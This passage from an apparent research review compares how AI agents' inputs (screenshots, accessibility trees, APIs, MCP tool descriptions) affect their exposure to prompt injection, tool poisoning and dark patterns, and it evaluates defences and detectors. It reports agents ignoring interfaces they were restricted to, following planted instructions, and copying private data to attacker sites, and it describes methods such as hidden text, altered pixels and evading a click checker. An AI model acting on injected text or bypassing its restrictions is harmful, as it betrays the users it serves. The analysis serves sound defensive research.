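Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, found much larger harness effects. They gave agents one software job that included finding an issue, editing a file and proposing the change for review. They tested seven harnesses and five models, and checked the results in the online repository. Using MCP cost between 0.43 and 29 times as much as using commands. One small model completed the task in every harness, but its cost varied 139-fold between them.

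The study also found that agents often ignored the interface they were supposed to use, which is a reason for caution about *GUI vs. CLI* because it enforced its restrictions through prompts. In another case, a faulty password setting made every MCP call fail, but the run looked like an ordinary partial success. Alier Forment and colleagues discovered the fault only because the agent mentioned it in its closing message. They used a single task and ran many combinations only once, so the exact ratios may not hold elsewhere. Still, if a comparison changes both the harness and the interface, we can't tell which one made the difference.

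### What structured data keeps out

An agent that reads only named fields can still be deceived, but it avoids many deceptions. None of the six notes on the bin-collection page is in the JSON record, because the record doesn't contain the page. Pop-ups, faint text and altered pixels can't reach the agent either.

The type of a field also limits what an attacker can put there. If the software accepts only numbers in the `subscription` field, an attacker who controls it can enter a false price but not a written instruction. The `notice` field accepts any text, so it can contain a false claim or an indirect prompt injection.

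Much of the useful data in APIs is free text that strangers wrote, including reviews, emails and calendar invitations. In the phone experiments by Deivasigamani and colleagues, instructions planted in calendar events, notes and contacts often succeeded. Those agents read the phone's accessibility tree, but a calendar API would normally return the same event description.

Valid data can also deceive an agent. Suppose a seller buys fake reviews and an API returns only the average rating, 4.8 out of 5. A visitor to the shop's page might notice that all the reviews appeared on the same day. The agent sees only the 4.8, which a product with real reviews could also have earned, so it can't distinguish the two cases from the average alone.

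An API can contain a dark pattern. A shop's `place_order` function might add insurance unless the agent sets an optional `insurance` value to false. A careful agent can avoid the charge if the function's description mentions this. But if the interface doesn't expose the option, the agent can't find out whether the order includes insurance, as in the earlier checkout example.

The user is also less likely to notice a deception, because there may be no page to watch. A user could open the calendar and find an instruction planted in an event, but would have to know to look for it. In practice, the agent therefore reads much that the user does not see.

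A structured API lets a designer keep risky fields from the agent. An agent that compares prices can request only `price` and `stock` and never receive the reviews, whereas a screenshot may show all three together. This doesn't work if the user wants to know which shoes are comfortable, because the answer is in the reviews.

An API that exposes only selected functions also limits what an attacker can achieve, as the read-only tools in Saxton's system do. A general command line offers less of this protection and can also bring in more untrusted text. In the Android study, for example, the phone's command line gives access to logs of notifications that may no longer be on the screen.

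### Tool descriptions as a way in

Tool servers add a channel that an ordinary web page doesn't have. Before the agent calls any tool, its harness gives the model a description of every one available. A legitimate description may tell the model which date format to use or which tool to call first, so the model is supposed to follow it. An attacker who writes or alters the description can put a malicious instruction in the same place as this guidance. Security researchers call this tool poisoning.

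A poisoned tool description can reach the agent even if the agent never uses that tool. Alier Forment and colleagues explain that the harness has to send the whole catalogue with every request because the model keeps nothing between requests. They were concerned about cost, but this also means the attacker's text is present at every step. In the earlier formula, P(reach) is 1 for any server the agent is connected to, unless the harness filters the list. OSWorld-MCP showed only the relevant tools to save space, which also reduces exposure.

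In the phone experiments, the poisoned guidance document worked in every trial, more reliably than text planted anywhere else in the same framework. This fits the idea that models trust guidance more than content. But the document wasn't a tool description, and both models were open models of moderate size, so we can't infer from this how often poisoned descriptions deceive the strongest agents.

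Deleting the descriptions would protect the agent, but Peng's test with poorer documentation suggests it would also make the agent less capable. Reviewing each description before connecting a server is more practical, but the server can change a description later, so the harness would also have to detect changes.

An agent relies less on tool descriptions when it uses a familiar command-line program. The model learned to use `git` during training, so a stranger can't change what it knows by editing a description. For an unfamiliar program, the agent has to read the help text, which the program's author controls. The output of any command can also contain text from strangers, such as an issue somebody else reported.

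Tool results raise the same problem as web pages, though a result may seem more trustworthy than a random page because the user or developer chose to connect the tool. A trusted email tool will still return an attacker's message unchanged, so the harness has to track who wrote the content as well as which tool delivered it.

### WebMCP and tools written by websites

Somebody, such as the user or an employer's IT department, usually decides in advance to connect an ordinary MCP server. WebMCP lets a website offer tools to an agent in the user's browser while the page is open. Google's developer guide *When to use WebMCP and MCP* (Klepper and Kulikowski, 2026) compares MCP to a company's call centre and WebMCP to an expert in its shop. It presents the two as complementary and says WebMCP makes the purpose of a site's features clearer to browser agents.

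A website could use WebMCP to offer a function that searches for flights or fills a basket, so the agent would no longer have to navigate menus. This could prevent many of the grounding errors that screen agents make, provided the site exposes the functions the user needs.

But the tool descriptions also come from the site. An agent that opens an unfamiliar shop from a search result could receive descriptions written by someone neither the user nor the developer has vetted. If the harness presents them to the model in the same way as its own tools, the model receives text from an untrusted page as if it were trusted guidance. A contaminated code library, like the one in the hidden-field attack by Liao and colleagues, might also be able to add or alter tools on a legitimate site.

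A tool's description may not match what the tool does. A function described as checking a price could place an order. A button can also have a false label, but a user watching the screen could read it, while tool descriptions are normally addressed only to the agent.

Peng proposes that interfaces label each operation as one that reads, changes or destroys data, so that an agent can identify the ones that need care. Such labels would help an agent avoid mistakes on an honest site, but an attacker who controls a site also writes its labels, so the browser has to decide independently which actions need the user's approval.

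## Direct comparisons: the same deception shown to different agents

The attack success rates in earlier sections come from experiments with different models, tasks and attacks, and any of these differences could explain why one kind of agent did worse than another. Isolating the effect of observation requires showing the same deception to agents that differ only in what they observe.

In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) came close to this comparison by testing one model, Claude Sonnet 4, on dark patterns in two agents. Browser Use, an open-source agent, gave the model a screenshot and a list of elements taken from the page's HTML. Anthropic's computer-use agent gave it only screenshots. Browser Use avoided 93.1% of pop-up advertisements, and the screenshot agent avoided 65.5%. The order reversed for advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons, where Browser Use avoided 46.7%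 and the screenshot agent avoided 83.9%.

### Nine dark patterns on live websites

SusBench used a browser extension to add 123 dark patterns to 55 real websites as the pages loaded. Most of the sites belonged to shops, restaurants and travel companies. Each of the benchmark's 313 tasks, such as ordering a pizza or booking a bus, exposed the agent to one of these patterns, and the extension recorded which option the agent chose.

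Twenty-nine people also each did 10 to 20 of the tasks, in what they thought was a simulated shopping study. Twenty-five of them believed the dark patterns came from the websites. The participants had a median age of 25 and most were well educated, so other shoppers might do worse.

The table shows how often, in percent, people and agents avoided each dark pattern. It excludes the 3.5% to 12.8% of tasks in which they never responded to the pattern. The three "elements" columns show Browser Use with different models, all of which also received screenshots.

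| Dark pattern | People | GPT-5, elements | Gemini 2.5 Pro, elements | Sonnet 4, elements | Sonnet 4, screenshots only | OpenAI agent, screenshots only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted option made more prominent | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.2 |
| Fake popularity claims | 90.9 | 93.3 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| Guilt-inducing wording | 85.3 | 93.9 | 91.2 | 87.5 | 97.1 | 82.9 |
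| Unrelated step that seems compulsory | 91.7 | 91.4 | 91.2 | 91.7 | 82.9 | 84.8 |
| Pop-up advertisement | 86.2 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 93.1 | 65.5 | 65.5 |
| Disguised advertisement | 60.0 | 69.0 | 45.2 | 46.7 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| Confusing wording | 46.7 | 42.9 | 51.2 | 52.3 | 34.1 | 44.1 |
| Paid option already selected | 44.1 | 36.7 | 13.3 | 33.3 | 18.8 | 24.1 |
| Hidden costs or conditions | 17.6 | 8.6 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 9.4 | 14.7 |
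| All | 67.5 | 68.3 | 63.8 | 66.0 | 62.4 | 63.7 |

The overall rates are all within six points of each other, and the study detected no overall difference among the agents and people. The kind of dark pattern mattered much more than which agent or person saw it.

Unlike the insurance box in the earlier checkout example, the paid option was visible to the agents, but they still left it selected in 63% to 87% of cases.

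The low scores for hidden costs are partly due to how the agents were scored. An agent was counted as avoiding this pattern only if it clicked a line of text that revealed the extra fee, so an agent that found the fee in the page's code without clicking would have been counted as deceived.

### A marked close button and a missing label

Guo and colleagues examined the agents' recorded runs to find out why the two kinds of advertisement had opposite effects. On the UPS website, the added pop-up had a hard-to-see close button in the corner. Browser Use had the button in its list of elements, so it drew a box around it on the screenshot, while the screenshot agents had to find the button unaided.

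On the Starbucks site, a fake checkout button had the word "Advertisement" in small letters above it. Browser Use drew its box around the button but not the label. The model therefore received what looked like a working checkout button, marked as clickable. The screenshot agents received the button and the label together in one image.

The label was presumably still in Browser Use's screenshot too, so adding the list would not have hurt an ideal agent. The list seems to have drawn the model's attention to the button and away from the words that explained it. This is a milder form of deception by omission, because the label only became less noticeable.

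These explanations are plausible, but they come from selected examples. Nobody tested them by moving the label inside the box or removing the box from the close button.

The samples are also small. The percentages imply that Sonnet 4 avoided 27 of 29 pop-ups with elements and 19 of 29 without. For disguised advertisements, the implied counts are 14 of 30 with elements and 26 of 31 without. Tested alone, these gaps have p-values of about 0.02 and 0.003, so either would be unusual if the two agents were equally easy to deceive. But the study made 135 comparisons, covering every pair of agents, and each agent against the people, on every dark pattern. Some large gaps would appear among so many comparisons by chance. After Guo and colleagues corrected for this, none of the differences was statistically significant.

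There is still some reason to take the pattern seriously. A broader test found that a dark pattern's effect depended on who encountered it (p < 0.001), but couldn't show which differences were responsible. OpenAI's agent, which also used only screenshots, had the same two rates as Anthropic's. All three versions of Browser Use did well on pop-ups. The GPT-5 version did much better than the other two on disguised advertisements, so the model matters as well.

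The two Sonnet 4 agents also had different harnesses. Part of the gap on pop-ups could come from how the agents click, since a small close button is harder to hit by coordinates than by element number.

### How many trials a small difference needs

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares agents that have the same model and harness but different observations. Its benchmark, TRAP, plants persuasive text with a button or link in copies of six popular websites. An attack succeeds if the agent clicks the button or link.

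Korgul and colleagues ran the comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash on a copy of Google Calendar. The attack succeeded in 9 of 104 trials (8.7%) when the agent received only the accessibility tree, and in 11 of 105 (10.5%) when it also received a screenshot. They found no significant difference and used the tree alone for the rest of the study.

This result shows very little either way. A 95% confidence interval for the effect of the screenshot runs from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 10. The number of trials per condition needed to detect a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ is approximately

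n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With p₁ = 9/104 and p₂ = 11/105, n is about 4,080. With 105 trials per condition, the smallest rise the test could reliably have detected was from 8.7% to about 22%.

A study can use fewer trials if it runs each attack under both conditions and analyses the cases where the results differ. If the results differed for 5% of attacks, about 1,200 pairs would be enough to detect the same gap.

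The agent in this test also completed only 13 of the users' tasks with the tree and 9 with the screenshot added. Because it struggled this much with a calendar, its results may not be a good guide to how a capable agent would respond.

### Larger comparisons

*Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in six harnesses on 505 attack tasks. Two of the harnesses were the text and vision configurations of Browser Use, which had almost identical overall attack success rates of 33.8% and 34.1%. But about a third of the tasks were harmful requests from the user, which don't depend on how the agent observes the page. Instructions planted in web pages succeeded 35.4% of the time with text and 40.6% with vision. For deceptive page designs, the rates were 37.1% and 36.2%.

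The study doesn't test whether the five-point gap for planted instructions is larger than chance would produce. The vision configuration may also have received text, since Guo and colleagues found both text and visual input when they inspected Browser Use's code.

The other harnesses differed far more from one another. With GPT-4o in both, Agent-E resisted 83.8% of attacks and Skyvern 2.0 resisted 42.9%. Agent-E filters the page before passing it to the model. When Wu and colleagues gave the model every page element instead, the share of attacks stopped at this stage fell from 56.9% to 50.7%. They tested this on only 100 tasks, so the filter's effect could be larger or close to zero.

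*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of adding an accessibility tree to screenshots. The agents worked on a Linux desktop connected to copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. The user asked for something ordinary, such as installing a program by following a forum post in which an attacker had planted instructions. The planted text was visible, so the agent could read it in either the screenshot or the accessibility tree.

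Adding the tree lowered the attack success rate in six of seven set-ups. The rate fell from 66.2% to 54.2% for GPT-4o, and from 31.2% to 16.4% for the computer-use version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It rose only for OpenAI's Operator with its safety checks switched on, from 7.6% to 8.5%. Liao and colleagues suggest that models recognise a planted instruction more easily when they receive it as text. In the phone experiments with hidden text, adding screenshots to a tree also lowered the success rate in most configurations.

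The tree also lowered success on the users' own tasks for all six agents, by 0.5 to 16.2 points, so some agents may have resisted attacks only because they got less done. That can't fully explain the results, because another version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed about 96% of the users' tasks with either input, yet attempted the attacker's goal in 48.8% of tests with the tree and 64.3% without it.

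A more serious problem is that the two conditions didn't cover the same tests. The published percentages fit about 215 tests per agent with the tree and about 830 without it. The choice of tests could matter a great deal, because attacks worked less often when the user gave detailed instructions. Without its safety checks, Operator fell for 41.4% of attacks after a vague request and 21.1% after a detailed one. Its 20.7% rate with the tree could therefore reflect a larger share of detailed requests as well as the tree's effect.

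### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

These studies suggest five conditions for comparing two kinds of observation:

1. The model must be the same. Testing several models is better, because a developer may have trained one of them mainly on screenshots.
2. The tasks must be the same, including how precisely the user states the request and where in the task the deception appears.
3. The action space must be the same. Otherwise an agent may click an advertisement because it missed the close button.
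4. The harness must be the same apart from the observation. In one test, Wu and colleagues gave Agent-E's planning component the user's original request. The share of attacks stopped during planning rose from 19.4% to 43.6%, with no change to what the agent observed of the page.
5. The attacker must be able to adapt to each input. Hidden text makes screenshots look safe, and altered pixels make an accessibility tree look safe. The useful comparison is between the highest success rates an attacker can achieve against each input with the same number of attempts.

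None of the studies in this section meets the fifth condition. All of them used fixed collections of attacks, so they measure how agents respond to those attacks, not how secure each input would be against a determined attacker. The matched studies of task success in the previous section don't have this limitation, because an ordinary task doesn't change in response to the agent.

A control without persuasive text is also useful, because without it researchers could blame the wording for failures that the form causes by itself. Wu and colleagues included such pages, for example a course-selection form that asked for a credit card number but gave no reason to enter one. On deceptive page designs, the text configuration of Browser Use took the unsafe action in 41.3% of cases without misleading text and 36.3% of cases with it.

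### Competence and manipulability

An agent can also appear secure because it is too weak to finish what the attacker wants. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested web agents on complete attacks instead of single steps. Attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but even the best agents of the time often failed to complete the attacker's goal. Evtimov and colleagues called this "security by incompetence".

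RedTeamCUA also shows a gap between attempting an attack and completing it. GPT-4o attempted the attacker's goal in 92.5% of tests and completed it in 66.2%. The gap was widest for attacks that tried to steal a file. On the forum, GPT-4o attempted 88.3% of these thefts, but no agent completed one. To steal a file, an agent has to find it, copy its contents and post them somewhere, whereas deleting one takes a single command.

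Liao and colleagues then ran newer models on 50 tests from start to finish, so that each agent had to find the page with the planted instruction by itself. They read every run and classified the result. In the terms of the earlier formula, their counts give the following probabilities:

| Model | P(reach) | P(adopt \| reach) | P(complete \| adopt) | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% | 91% | 78% | 50% |
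| Claude Opus 4 | 78% | 77% | 80% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 89% | 97% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.5 were about equally willing to follow the instruction. Opus 4.5 did more harm because it nearly always found the page and finished the job. Opus 4.6 was at least as capable, but it recognised the attack and refused in half of the tests. The oldest and newest models in the table have the same overall rate of 50%, but for different reasons.

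These rates are high partly because Liao and colleagues chose the 50 tests on which attacks had worked best against earlier agents. But they did not adapt the attacks to Opus 4.6, and reworded attacks might have got past its defences.

In TRAP, where the attacker needs only one click, DeepSeek-R1 was deceived more often than both a less capable model and a more capable one. It completed 67% of ordinary tasks and fell for 43% of attacks. Llama 4 Maverick completed 22% and fell for 17%, while GPT-5 completed 89% and fell for 13%. An agent of middling ability may be able to find the attacker's button but not reliably recognise it as a trap.

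Wu and colleagues tried to remove the effect of incompetence by giving each attack a harmless twin that required the same actions. If an agent carried out neither the attack nor its twin, they left that attack out of its results. Even after this correction, more capable agents weren't always more resistant. Skyvern 2.0 had the necessary ability in 85.3% of cases, the most of any harness, but resisted only 58.0% of attacks, the second-lowest rate. Agent-E had the ability in 61.3% of cases and resisted 79.8% of attacks. Among the models, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest overall attack success rate, at 22.9%, but planted instructions succeeded against it more often than against the much smaller Qwen3-VL-30B (36.0% compared with 27.8%).

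Developers can improve resistance separately. Anthropic's later results for Claude Opus 5 suggest that the improvement in Opus 4.6 continued, though they don't compare screenshots with text.

The same distinction matters when a designer adds an input. Suppose an agent that always receives the planted text adopts it 40% of the time and completes the attack in half of those cases, for an attack success rate of 20%. The designer then adds a list of page elements, which helps the agent recognise planted text and click accurately. If adoption falls to 30% but completion rises to 90%, the agent is harder to deceive, yet the attack success rate rises to 27%.

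## Combining inputs and checking one against another

When an agent receives both an accessibility tree and a screenshot, an attacker can target either one, but the agent can also compare them. Whether the added exposure or the ability to compare matters more depends on how the agent combines the two inputs.

### Acting on either input or requiring both

Suppose an attacker hides text in a page's accessibility tree and also draws a pop-up on the screen, both to push the agent towards the same purchase. The hidden text alone works 40% of the time, and the pop-up alone works 30% of the time.

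One design acts on anything it finds in either input. It resists only if both deceptions fail, so the combined attack succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − 0.4)(1 − 0.3) = 0.58

Another design reads the two inputs separately and acts only if both readings lead to the same action. The attack then succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

Both figures are correct only if the two attacks are independent, so that the agent is no more likely to fall for the pop-up when it falls for the hidden text. This is doubtful if the same model reads both inputs, because whatever makes it fall for one probably makes it more likely to fall for the other. For example, agents in an earlier experiment gave in more often when the user's request was vague. Suppose half of all requests are vague, and on these the hidden text works 70% of the time and the pop-up 50%. On the rest, each works 10% of the time. The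 averages are still 40% and 30%, but the attack now succeeds 52% of the time against the first design and 18% against the second. In the extreme case, where the model falls for the hidden text every time it falls for the pop-up, the figures are 40% and 30%, and requiring agreement gives no more protection than using the screenshot alone.

These sums are also valid only if reading one deception doesn't change the response to the other. If one model reads both together, text in the tree could make the pop-up seem legitimate, or a clumsy pop-up could make the model suspicious of the whole page.

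An attacker may need only one deception, even when an agent checks two inputs against each other. A visible product review appears in both the tree and the screenshot, so the two inputs agree about it, which shows only that the review is on the page. Requiring the inputs to agree helps mainly against content that reaches just one of them, such as hidden text or altered pixels.

Requiring agreement also makes the agent less capable. If each input contains what the agent needs for 90% of actions, again independently, an agent that can use either input has enough information 99% of the time, while one that needs both has enough only 81% of the time. The second agent could not click an unnamed icon or edit a drawing on a canvas. Adding screenshots improves task success partly because of such cases, where one input supplies what the other lacks.

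Most hybrid agents follow neither design strictly, but pass all their inputs to one model and leave it to weigh them. In the phone experiments, adding a screenshot did nothing to stop instructions hidden in accessibility metadata, so we can't assume a model will compare its inputs unprompted. The TRAP comparison of agents with and without screenshots was too small to settle the question.

### Checking the tree against the screenshot

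The harness can make the comparison itself, before the model reads anything. A full check would work roughly like this:

1. The harness captures the tree and the screenshot as close together in time as possible.
2. It asks the browser for the position of each element in the tree and sets aside those outside the window.
3. For each remaining element, it reads the text in that part of the screenshot with text-recognition software.
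4. It compares this text with the element's name in the tree, allowing for small reading errors.
5. It flags text in the tree that isn't on the screen, and text on the screen that isn't in the tree.
6. It removes the flagged text, marks it as unconfirmed or asks the user.

On the bin-collection page, this check would flag the white text and the note in the image description, which are in the tree but can't be read on the screen. It would not flag the visible note.

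It would also flag a lot of harmless text written for screen readers, such as the "Archive" label on the email page and most image descriptions. The harness could exempt short labels, which leave little room for an instruction, but a short label can still be false.

Text below the edge of the window causes a different problem. If the harness passes it unchecked, an attacker can put hidden text there, but if the harness withholds it until the agent scrolls down, the agent loses one of the tree's main advantages, its coverage of the whole page at once. Pages that are still loading also cause false alarms, because a price or a pop-up can change between the two captures. Waiting and checking again would remove many of these but would slow the agent.

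Nobody seems to have published the error rates of such a comparison across whole pages, including how often it flags ordinary websites. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes one narrower version, a browser tool that reads the styling of each piece of text from the browser instead of using a screenshot. The prototype looks for text that is nearly transparent or very small. It doesn't compute colour contrast, so it would probably miss the white text on the bin-collection page.

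*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) checks only the element the agent is about to click. One model chooses a point on the screenshot. A second model receives that point, the original instruction and the page's structure, and checks for a mismatch, such as a transparent layer over the button or a frame labelled as an advertisement. This might have caught the fake checkout button on the Starbucks page in SusBench. The check can fail because the attacker may also have written the page's structure. The paper shows that an attacker who controls an interactive banner can rewrite its code to get past the check.

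In another version, the second model, usually from a different company, checks the first model's reading against the same screenshot. Using a different company's model makes the two readings more independent, because pixels adjusted to fool one model are less likely to fool both. The readings won't be fully independent, since some of the altered pictures in the earlier experiments also affected models that the attackers hadn't used to make them.

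### Dropping covered elements

A harness can also change the observation without comparing two inputs, for instance by removing any element that lies underneath another. The agent on the airline website would then have had to deal with the privacy notice first.

The effect of this step alone on task success is unclear. In the A11y-Compressor experiment, separating pop-ups from the background slightly lowered success when it was the only change, but a combination of changes that included it raised success. The closest figures on removing elements are for cost. Vardanyan had a small model trim each tree to the parts relevant to the task. The main agent then made 34% more tool calls, because it sometimes had to request missing information, but the total cost fell by 57%.

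A harness that drops covered elements can also help an attacker by removing evidence of deception. If a malicious app draws a false login page over a real one, an unfiltered tree may still list the real page underneath, and the contradiction could alert the agent.

### Labelling text by source

Models have trouble telling from a screenshot who wrote what. A harness could label each item with its source, but if the model only reads the labels, it may ignore them. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the labels in the harness and uses them to decide what the model receives.

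In one system, the user lists the websites whose operators they trust. Those operators mark which parts of a page strangers wrote and which parts are private. On a shop's page, the main model receives the product's name and price as usual, but a placeholder such as "var_2" in place of a customer's review. It can send the placeholder to a second model that has no tools, for example to summarise the review for the user. The summary comes back as another placeholder. The main model can also ask to read the review, but the harness then treats everything the agent does from that point on as possibly influenced by a stranger, and asks the user before any click or form submission on a trusted site.

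Zverev and colleagues tested this with five current models on 28 linked websites of their own, using 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They made the worst-case assumption that an attacker could dictate a model's response whenever the model read untrusted text. No attack succeeded. This result follows from the design as long as the labels are right, so it is less surprising than it would be in an ordinary test.

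Agents with this protection completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model. They had the best result of any system tested with two of the five models, but agents that could read everything did better with the other three. Part of the advantage with Claude Opus 5.5 was an artifact of the test, because hiding passwords and phishing messages from the main model stopped its safety filter from blocking some tasks.

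The agent interrupted the user an average of 1.84 times per completed task, and the researchers assumed that the user always recognises a bad request. Website operators would also have to label their pages and keep the labels correct. The system works on accessibility trees, so a hybrid agent would need to blank out the same review in its screenshot.

### Limiting the agent to the relevant site

A stricter approach would let the agent read only the site its task concerns. Some browsers already drop frames from other sites, which keeps out both malicious advertisements and useful content. This approach would rule out tasks that need more than one site. In the test by Zverev and colleagues, 22 of 56 tasks required moving information between sites, so an agent confined to one site could have completed at most 61%. They deliberately included such tasks, and ordinary users may need them less often.

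*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SOPGuard, a system that restricts what an agent writes instead of what it reads. SOPGuard records which site each piece of information came from. If the agent is about to type information from one site into another, the browser stops and asks the user.

They first measured how often agents leak information without this protection. The agent handled private data on one site, then visited another that contained planted instructions. Under the simpler of two kinds of attack, the open-source browser BrowserOS, running GPT-5.4, copied the data to the second site in 3% to 100% of runs, depending on the pair of sites. The agent also leaked data without an attacker. When a page displayed private data from another site in a frame and the user asked the agent to write a summary of the whole page in a text box, it included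 the private data every time.

SOPGuard reduced both rates to zero, but the rates exclude transfers that the user approves, so somebody who clicks "Approve" without reading could still lose the data. On three general benchmarks with three models, task success changed by no more than 1.2 points in either direction, which is within the variation between runs. Tasks took 2% to 6% longer. These effects are small partly because of the benchmarks, since an agent that stays on one site never triggers the request for approval.

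A site's web address is also a crude guide to trust. A shop's pages can contain both a stranger's review and the user's saved address, so an agent could copy the user's address into a public comment without leaving the site. In the worst-case test by Zverev and colleagues, between 53.2% and 73.2% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, though it wasn't designed to stop many of them.

### Detectors for text and for images

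The other common defence is a separate program that examines each observation and raises an alarm if it finds an attack. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 such detectors, counting combinations, on six known attacks, most of which have appeared in earlier sections. It also recorded which observations each attack contaminates. In the table, a detector group catches an attack if any detector in it raises an alarm.

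| Attack | Screenshot | Tree | Page source | Caught by text detectors | Caught by image detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered product picture | yes | no | no | 40% with an explicit instruction, 8% without | 12% |
| Deceptive form field | yes | yes | yes | 100% with an explicit instruction, 0% without | 84% |
| Pop-up | yes | yes | not listed | 1% | 85% |
| Planted post or issue | yes | yes | yes | 61% | 100% |
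| Altered page pixels | yes | no | yes | not tested | 13% |
| Planted emails, messages and pop-ups | yes | yes | yes | 71% of emails and messages, 98% of web text | 95% |

The altered product pictures reach text detectors through captions that a model writes for each image. The entry for pop-ups is odd because Liu and colleagues added them by editing the page's source, so they should appear there too.

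All six attacks can contaminate the screenshot, but this is weak evidence about screenshots in general because the researchers chose attacks on web agents that mostly receive images. Text and image detectors miss different attacks. Text detectors almost never caught the pop-ups, apparently because the surrounding text obscured the instruction, while image detectors caught most of them. Neither kind reliably caught altered pictures, and text detectors never caught deceptive form fields that lacked an explicit instruction.

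An alarm from either detector should therefore be enough to stop the agent, even if the agent needs agreement between its inputs before it acts. When Liu and colleagues' test required a majority of the detectors for one kind of input to agree, false alarms disappeared, but the average share of attacks caught fell from 31% to 6% for text and from 50% to 1% for images. Most of the detectors were weak and missed attacks that the good ones caught, so those attacks did not get a majority.

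Accepting an alarm from any detector increases false alarms. Together, the image detectors flagged 16.8% of harmless screenshots. One of them, GPT-4o with a suitable prompt, flagged only 0.3% by itself and caught between 75% and 94% of each of the four attacks that visibly change the page. Adding the weaker detectors improved the catch rate slightly but made the system much more disruptive.

Even a small error rate adds up. The text detectors raised a false alarm on 2.5% of harmless comments, and the pages in the test had about 6.7 comments each. If the errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm on a page is

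1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.717 ≈ 0.155

An agent that reads 20 such pages in a task would then meet at least one false alarm about 97% of the time.

Attackers can also adapt. When the researchers rewrote the planted posts to avoid explicit instructions, PromptArmor, one of the best text detectors, caught 36% of them, about half its earlier share. A simple text classifier trained on the original posts caught 90% of them but none of the other attacks.

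#### BrowseSafe

BrowseSafe, the detector that Zhang and colleagues trained on their own sample pages, reads only HTML. It splits long pages into pieces and flags a page if any piece looks malicious. It caught 84.1% of attacks on their test pages, and the published accuracy implies false alarms on about 2% of harmless pages. It took less than a second per page, compared with 23 to 36 seconds for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was slightly less accurate.

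The pages contained harmless hidden text, form fields and comments, because real pages do. More than 20 detectors averaged 90.2% accuracy on pages without these distractions and 81.2% on pages with three of them. This suggests that many detectors react to hidden text even when it is harmless, and that a check of the tree against the screenshot would have the same problem. The detectors were also better at finding attacks in hidden elements than in rewritten visible passages, which gives attackers another reason to use visible text.

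BrowseSafe did much worse when Wang and colleagues tested it on their own pages. It missed between 41% and 64% of attacks, depending on the type of site, and raised false alarms on 7% to 39% of harmless pages. A newer detector, *WARD* (2026), missed at most 2% of attacks but raised false alarms on 26% to 47% of harmless pages. The attack pages were mostly synthetic and the harmless ones came from real websites, so the detectors may have reacted partly to that difference. Still, a drop this large suggests that a detector's results on its developers' own test poorly predict its results elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues saw a smaller decline themselves when they tested attacks in parts of the page that the training data hadn't covered.

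#### SnapGuard

*SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack detector for agents that have only a screenshot. The detector checks whether the image is unusually smooth, because altered pixels and large planted banners tend to reduce the fine variation of an ordinary page. It also looks for instructions to the reader, such as to follow a link or enter a password. Before reading the text, it inverts the brightest areas of the image, which can bring out faint words on a white background.

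SnapGuard caught 66% of attacks and took 1.8 seconds per image, while GPT-4o caught 55% and took 14.5 seconds. SnapGuard's main advantage was in detecting altered pixels. It caught 75% of altered product pictures when given the picture alone, compared with 4% for GPT-4o. When the alteration covered a whole page, SnapGuard caught 53% and GPT-4o caught none. But SnapGuard caught only 13% of full screenshots that contained an altered product picture. It also raised false alarms on 14% of harmless screenshots, while GPT-4o raised almost none. That rate would be hard to tolerate in an agent that takes a new screenshot after every action.

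#### Detecting an attack or just an addition

A detector can score very well without recognising anything malicious. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The classifier's score is the chance that it ranks an attacked step above a clean one, where 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.998 for malicious banners on the screen, 0.705 for text planted in the accessibility tree and 0.771 for text in tool results.

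The researchers then replaced the words on the banners with gibberish of the same length. The classifier still scored 0.998 against clean screens, and it couldn't tell the gibberish from the malicious banners (0.489). For the planted text, comparing each prompt's length with that of its clean version was enough to separate them perfectly, so that test couldn't show whether the classifier responded to the content. The final test had only 20 task recordings, and the classifier did somewhat better at separating malicious banners from ordinary instructions (0.718). But a detector that reacts to any added banner would also react to harmless ones, such as cookie notices.

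## Robots: internal state, cameras and other sensors

A designer can give a web agent either a page's source code or a picture of the page. For a robot, the nearest equivalent to source code is a list of the exact position and speed of the robot and every object around it. A simulator keeps such a list to calculate what happens next. In the real world, a laboratory can measure part of it with motion capture, in which fixed cameras follow markers attached to objects. Homes and streets have no markers, so a robot there has to rely on its joint sensors, ordinary cameras, and lidar or depth cameras, which measure distance.

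### Learning from state and from pixels

*DeepMind Control Suite* (2018) introduced a widely used set of tests that shows what an agent loses by working from images. The agent controls simulated bodies, from a pole on a cart to a humanoid, in tasks such as balancing and walking. It can earn up to one point at each of 1,000 steps. The suite's developers trained the same algorithm, D4PG, on the exact state and on images, for 100 million steps each.

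| Task | Score from state | Score from images |
|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 967 | 993 |
| Reach a target with a two-part arm | 987 | 967 |
| Run on two legs | 840 | 567 |
| Swim to a target as a fish | 844 | 72 |
| Bring a ball to a target | 896 | 1 |
| Walk as a humanoid | 931 | 3 |

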